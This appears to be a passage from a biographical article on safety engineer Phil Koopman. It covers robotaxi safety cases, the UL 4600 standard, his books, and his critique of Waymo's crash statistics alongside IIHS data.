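If test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe, its maker needs another method. Koopman favoured the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries had used safety cases for many years. In a safety case, a large claim such as "this robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix" rests on many smaller claims.

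A small part of a robotaxi's safety case might go like this:

- **Claim:** a passenger can stop the car in an emergency.
- **Argument:** the cabin has a red button, and pressing it stops the car whatever the driving software is doing.
- **Evidence:** engineers pressed the button 500 times at different speeds, and the car stopped every time.

Suppose someone finds from the wiring that the button only sends a signal to the computer that drives the car. The button will not work if that computer freezes, so the claim is false. The 500 tests were genuine, but the computer was working in all of them. To repair the case, the company would have to connect the button to the brakes without going through the computer, then test it with the computer deliberately frozen.

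Koopman found wiring like this in a real robotaxi. He told Embedded that he looked at the design only after riding in the car, and that he would not have got in if he had known. He has since heard that the company fixed it.

Under a pass-or-fail test, a regulator might require every robotaxi to stop within a set distance when someone presses the button, and this car would pass. Such a test is easy to apply and gives every company the same target, but it covers only the conditions it specifies. A safety case has to explain why the car will also be safe in other conditions, which gives critics an argument to challenge. But it is much harder to judge, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether it is good enough.

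### UL 4600

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organization that develops product-safety standards, worked with Koopman and Edge Case Research to turn this approach into a standard for products that operate without human supervision. Older car standards generally assumed that a driver was present to take over, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *UL 4600*. Koopman travelled to win support for the new standard, and by his own calculation he averaged about 25 miles an hour, day and night, for a year, which comes to about 219,000 miles.

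UL issued the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. It says an international panel proposed changes to the standard, reviewed them and voted on them. A GBH biography of Koopman says he "originated" the standard, while one from AutoSens, a conference organizer, calls him its "principal technical contributor". He told Congress that he was its primary author. These descriptions are compatible with UL's account, since a panel can amend and approve a text that one person mostly wrote.

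UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not set a score that the vehicle must reach. It contains long lists of hazards and other topics, called prompts, that the company must consider. Koopman said that this would help ensure safety "without overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". The second edition, in March 2022, revised the rules for safety cases and for assessing them, and added a requirement that occupants be able to get out safely on demand, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). The third edition added self-driving trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The third edition was still current in June 2026.

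The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, includes UL 4600 in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. But among truck developers, references to safety cases are easier to find than references to UL 4600. Torc (2025), which plans to launch driverless trucks in 2027, hired Edge Case to assess its safety case against two other sets of industry guidance and did not mention UL 4600. PlusAI, another developer of self-driving trucks, reported "Safety Case Readiness" of 93.4 per cent for the first half of 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. That figure presumably measures how much of its safety case the company has finished rather than how safe its trucks are.

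The main objection to safety cases is that a company can write a persuasive one for an unsafe product. Its engineers choose the claims and collect the evidence, and they know which conclusion their employer wants. They may overlook a hazard or decide not to look for it.

UL 4600 addresses this partly through its prompts, which keep engineers from forgetting the listed hazards. The standard also calls for an assessor independent of the design team, and for data from vehicles in use that would reveal a false claim. These measures should work better against honest mistakes than against a company determined to hide a problem. The assessor may also depend on the company for business. Edge Case, for example, is assessing the safety case of Torc, which is the first commercial partner for Guardian.

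Koopman did not think a voluntary standard was enough. In 2023 he asked Congress to make companies follow UL 4600 and several other industry standards, and said that safety also depended on regulators, independent assessment and access to the courts. His proposal would still have let manufacturers certify their own compliance.

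## Later books, retirement and present work

UL 4600 requires a company to argue that its vehicle is acceptably safe, but does not define how safe that is. Koopman addressed the question in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), a book on measuring and predicting the safety of self-driving cars. He wrote it for regulators and for engineers at the companies that build the cars. "As safe as a human driver" is a vague target, because the driver could be drunk, average or careful, in an old car or a new one. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), Koopman called a net reduction in harm only the starting point.

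The book's readers included some he had not expected, among them insurers and a state representative in Washington. He told Embedded in November 2025 that he avoids equations because they put off so many people, and that his readers need only know how to work out an average. *The UL 4600 Guidebook*, also from 2022, is a companion for people who have to apply the standard.

*Understanding Checksums & Cyclic Redundancy Codes* (2024) came out of a hobby project that lasted Koopman's whole time at Carnegie Mellon, and he calls it "ultra geeky". It is about detecting errors in data, not self-driving cars. A checksum is a small number that a device calculates from a message and sends with it so that the receiver can check whether the message has changed. Suppose the message is 3, 5, 7 and the checksum is the total, 15. If electrical noise turns the 5 into a 4, the receiver gets a total of 14 and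 rejects the message. But if it also turns the 3 into a 4, the total is 15 again and the receiver accepts bad data. With a cyclic redundancy code, the device treats the message as one long binary number and sends the remainder from a special kind of division, which catches many errors that a simple total would miss. Engineers have to consider how noisy a device's surroundings are when they choose between such methods.

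### Embodied AI Safety

Koopman's *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) is about machine-learning-based AI that senses and acts in the physical world, such as a robotaxi or a household robot. He uses robotaxis to show what the makers of all such machines will have to deal with. The reader he had in mind was Junko Yoshida, a technology journalist he met when she was covering unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles for the trade paper EE Times. She understands technology well but did not train as an engineer.

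Koopman thinks that anyone who builds these machines needs to know safety engineering, security, machine learning and human factors. He said in the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman* that many robotaxi problems came from teams that were weak in one of these subjects.

Safety engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each hazard is, and then reduce the risks. Many programmers instead assume that software is safe if it has no bugs. Koopman's counterexample is a rental scooter that brakes suddenly and throws its rider. He did not remember the details of the real cases, so he supposed that the scooter had a rule to stop if the rider had not paid. The programmers might implement that rule perfectly, but if no rule forbids braking hard at speed, a fault in the payment system could throw someone off. Testers won't look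 for the problem because they test only the rules they have. The maker could remove the hazard without changing the software by fitting brakes too weak to throw a rider.

Security matters because an attacker can make a safety case false. For example, a company may assume that its chips contain the program it sent to the supplier, but an attacker may bribe someone at the supplier to install a different one.

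Machine learning undermines the older assumptions that software does the same thing every time it runs and that a person will decide when the rain is too heavy or the road too icy to set out. A robotaxi has nobody on board to make that decision, so its computer has to detect conditions it can't handle.

A driver supervising an automated car that has stopped at a thousand red lights in a row will not be ready when it fails to stop at the next one. Koopman objects to companies that rely on such drivers and then blame them for crashes. He uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a driver who protects the manufacturer by absorbing the blame, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

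### Constraints instead of total risk

In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) proposes that a system is acceptably safe only if it meets every constraint set by regulators, road users, insurers and others with a stake in it. A low crash rate would be one of those constraints. He offers this as an alternative to treating the system with the lowest total risk as the safest, a view that follows naturally from engineers' usual definition of risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm.

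He illustrates the difference with robotaxis that blocked fire engines by stopping in fire station driveways. A fleet might prevent 100 injuries a year compared with human drivers but cause two by delaying fire engines. Judged on total risk, it prevents a net 98 injuries, so the company has little reason to fix the problem. The company would also have trouble estimating the two injuries in advance, because the harm from a blocked driveway depends on whether there is a fire. Under Koopman's approach, the company must also keep its cars out of the way of fire engines, however many injuries it prevents elsewhere.

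He judges each case by what a competent and careful human driver would have done, not by a standard of perfection. If the axle had broken, a human could not have moved the car either, but usually a human could have moved it another 20 feet, even at one mile an hour.

Some constraints would concern who bears the risk. Koopman pointed out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department were in the Tenderloin, a poor district. That number alone does not show an unfair burden, since it is not adjusted for how much robotaxis drove there.

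A reader of his newsletter objected that robotaxis would be worth accepting if they prevented many deaths overall, even if they were less safe in a few rare situations. Koopman replied that nobody will know the overall effect for years, and that until then society will compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time. He conceded that this may not be the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds. He was mostly predicting how the public will judge robotaxis, and his reply does not show that the public would be right.

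In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that people overrate their own driving, and that this illusion is delaying cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Koopman describes a similar tendency for people to ask of each crash whether they would have avoided it themselves, but he suggests that manufacturers might treat it as one more constraint to meet. If Slotkin is right about the lives at stake, a strict set of constraints could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

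### The mileage argument

On 24 October 2023, Koopman told San Francisco officials that nobody knew when self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers. In his slides, *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* (Koopman, 2023), he said that each company had driven about 5 million miles in the city, but proof would take more than 100 million. He compared declaring victory at that point to getting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon.

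Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, a computer would cause an average of 0.05 deaths in 5 million miles. For rare, independent events, the chance of seeing none is *e* raised to the power of minus the expected number, which here is *e*^−0.05, or about 95 per cent. A computer ten times as deadly as a human would still have a 61 per cent chance of causing no deaths (*e*^−0.5). The officials could therefore learn almost nothing about the death rate from 5 million miles without a death.

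The distances are now much greater. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is still too few to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, as Waymo accepts. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would cause an average of 2.7 deaths over that distance, and would have a 25 per cent chance of causing one or none.

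Injuries are far more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over the same distance on the same kinds of street. Its cars had about three, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found a similar result. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In those years robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes, so the researchers read the description of every robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64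 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | Waymo |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | Waymo |
| Any airbag deployed | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | Waymo |
| Any crash worth reporting to police | 4.06 | 1.28 | 68% | IIHS |

In Waymo's figures, the human rate for injury crashes is nearly as high as the IIHS rate for all crashes, because Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, and they probably don't produce the reduction Waymo reports, because IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes without either adjustment.

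### His objections in 2026

Koopman still calls Waymo's claims overstated. The notes for the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* list most of his reasons. The newer data weaken some of those reasons more than others.

Koopman objects that many robotaxis drive around with nobody inside to be hurt. Empty cars can explain only a small part of the difference, because Waymo counts injuries to anyone in a crash and reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes that set them off is just as large.

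His complaint about weak human baselines is partly right. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive ones because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Still, to match Waymo, careful drivers would have to be in fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver, including crashes that other people cause. Newer cars do not explain the gap either, since Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in recent models. Koopman also distrusts human data from the pandemic, but the IIHS researchers got much the same result when they left out 2021.

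Professional drivers might be a tougher benchmark for Waymo. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has more crashes involving serious injury or death than New York's for-hire fleet, but fewer injury crashes overall. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, rejects the claim. By Waymo's count, these serious crashes are so rare that reclassifying a few would change the rate considerably.

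A stronger objection is that Waymo's software keeps changing. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, so a dangerous new version could do harm for some time before it showed in the total. The company's reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), and was unchanged six months later. Updates so far have evidently not undone the benefit, but this doesn't guarantee that the next one will be safe, and for that Waymo relies on its own safety case.

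Waymo reports 87 per cent fewer injury crashes in Atlanta, one of its newer markets, over 8.6 million miles. In Austin it reports 84 per cent fewer. But the IIHS researchers, using a small sample from the early months in Austin, found slightly more crashes of all kinds than for human drivers. The benefit seems to carry over to new cities, but none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow.

Koopman also argues that companies play down the work of remote staff. He described a Waymo that stopped at a red light, was unsure of the colour and asked a remote assistant, who wrongly said it was green. The car went through, and a rider on a moped or light motorcycle fell while trying to avoid it. The crash rates remain valid despite such mistakes because they measure the whole service, including its staff, but the mistakes matter more as fleets grow. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle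 Success*, Yoshida and Koopman mention a power cut that stranded robotaxis across a city because there was too little remote help.

The moped case also shows a gap in Waymo's comparison, which leaves out crashes where nothing touches the Waymo car. The police data on human drivers leave out untouched vehicles too, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But if robotaxis cause more of these crashes than human drivers do, for instance by braking for no reason, the figures will not show it.

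The good results cover only Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Its competitors do not, so people outside those companies cannot calculate their crash rates.

Koopman's main objection is to how robotaxis drive, even when they do not crash. They have passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and blocked emergency vehicles, usually without hitting anything. He and Yoshida think the public wants careful and competent drivers, and that a driver who runs red lights is neither, even if luck prevents a crash. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile, but a lower injury rate does not resolve this objection.

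Koopman also doubts that robotaxis are the best way to make roads safer. In *The Greenwashing of Robotaxis*, he recommends automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, and warns that cheap robotaxis may draw passengers away from safer buses and trains. By Waymo's figures, rear-end crashes are about a quarter of all crashes and emergency braking halves them, so it prevents roughly one crash in eight. That is a far smaller reduction per car than Waymo's own, but carmakers can fit emergency braking to millions of cars, while robotaxis are still a tiny share of traffic.

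### Advice to governments

Koopman has taken these arguments to legislators and city officials. He opposed a Kansas bill on self-driving vehicles in 2022 and testified before the U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2023. That October he advised San Francisco to make companies report crashes, traffic violations and disruption to emergency services, and to make sure someone could audit the reports. He also said there should be no deaths for several years. A fleet that drives only a few million miles should rarely kill anyone if it is as safe as a human driver, so an early death would be a warning.

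Koopman's main legal proposal is to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver and to make the manufacturer pay if the computer falls short. If a human driver ran a red light and broke a cyclist's arm, the cyclist could sue for negligence and would only have to show that the driver was careless. If a robotaxi did the same, the cyclist might have to prove that the product was defective, which could mean hiring experts to examine the software. Koopman estimates that such a case is not worth bringing unless the loss exceeds $1 million to $10 million, so companies face no real consequence for smaller harms. He has written three law journal papers on the subject with a law professor.

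The National Safety Council named Koopman to its Mobility Safety Advisory Group in 2022, and the International System Safety Society made him its Educator of the Year in 2023, according to Digital Futures. In 2024 he received the Industry Legend award at the Self-Driving Industry Awards, despite his frequent criticism of the industry.

### Since retirement

By the time Koopman retired from Carnegie Mellon in 2025, half of his embedded systems course was about software quality, and the rest was split between safety and security. He is now emeritus. In November 2025 he described himself as "soft retired", meaning he no longer had to be in Pittsburgh every week to teach but was still doing plenty of consulting. He had made four trips to Europe in September and October to speak at events, and was taking a break from writing books. He wanted to work on embedded systems more broadly and spend less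 time on self-driving cars.

Self-driving cars are still his main public subject. He gave a talk on embodied AI at the Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo Conference on 23 June 2026 (James, 2026), and he writes a newsletter called *Autonomous System Safety*. Early in 2026 he and Yoshida began a joint series, *Phil & Junko on AV Safety*. For most topics, each writes an essay and they record a podcast together, sometimes with a guest. One guest, Kristin Poland, a deputy director at the National Transportation Safety Board, discussed with them how well people can supervise a car that mostly drives itself.
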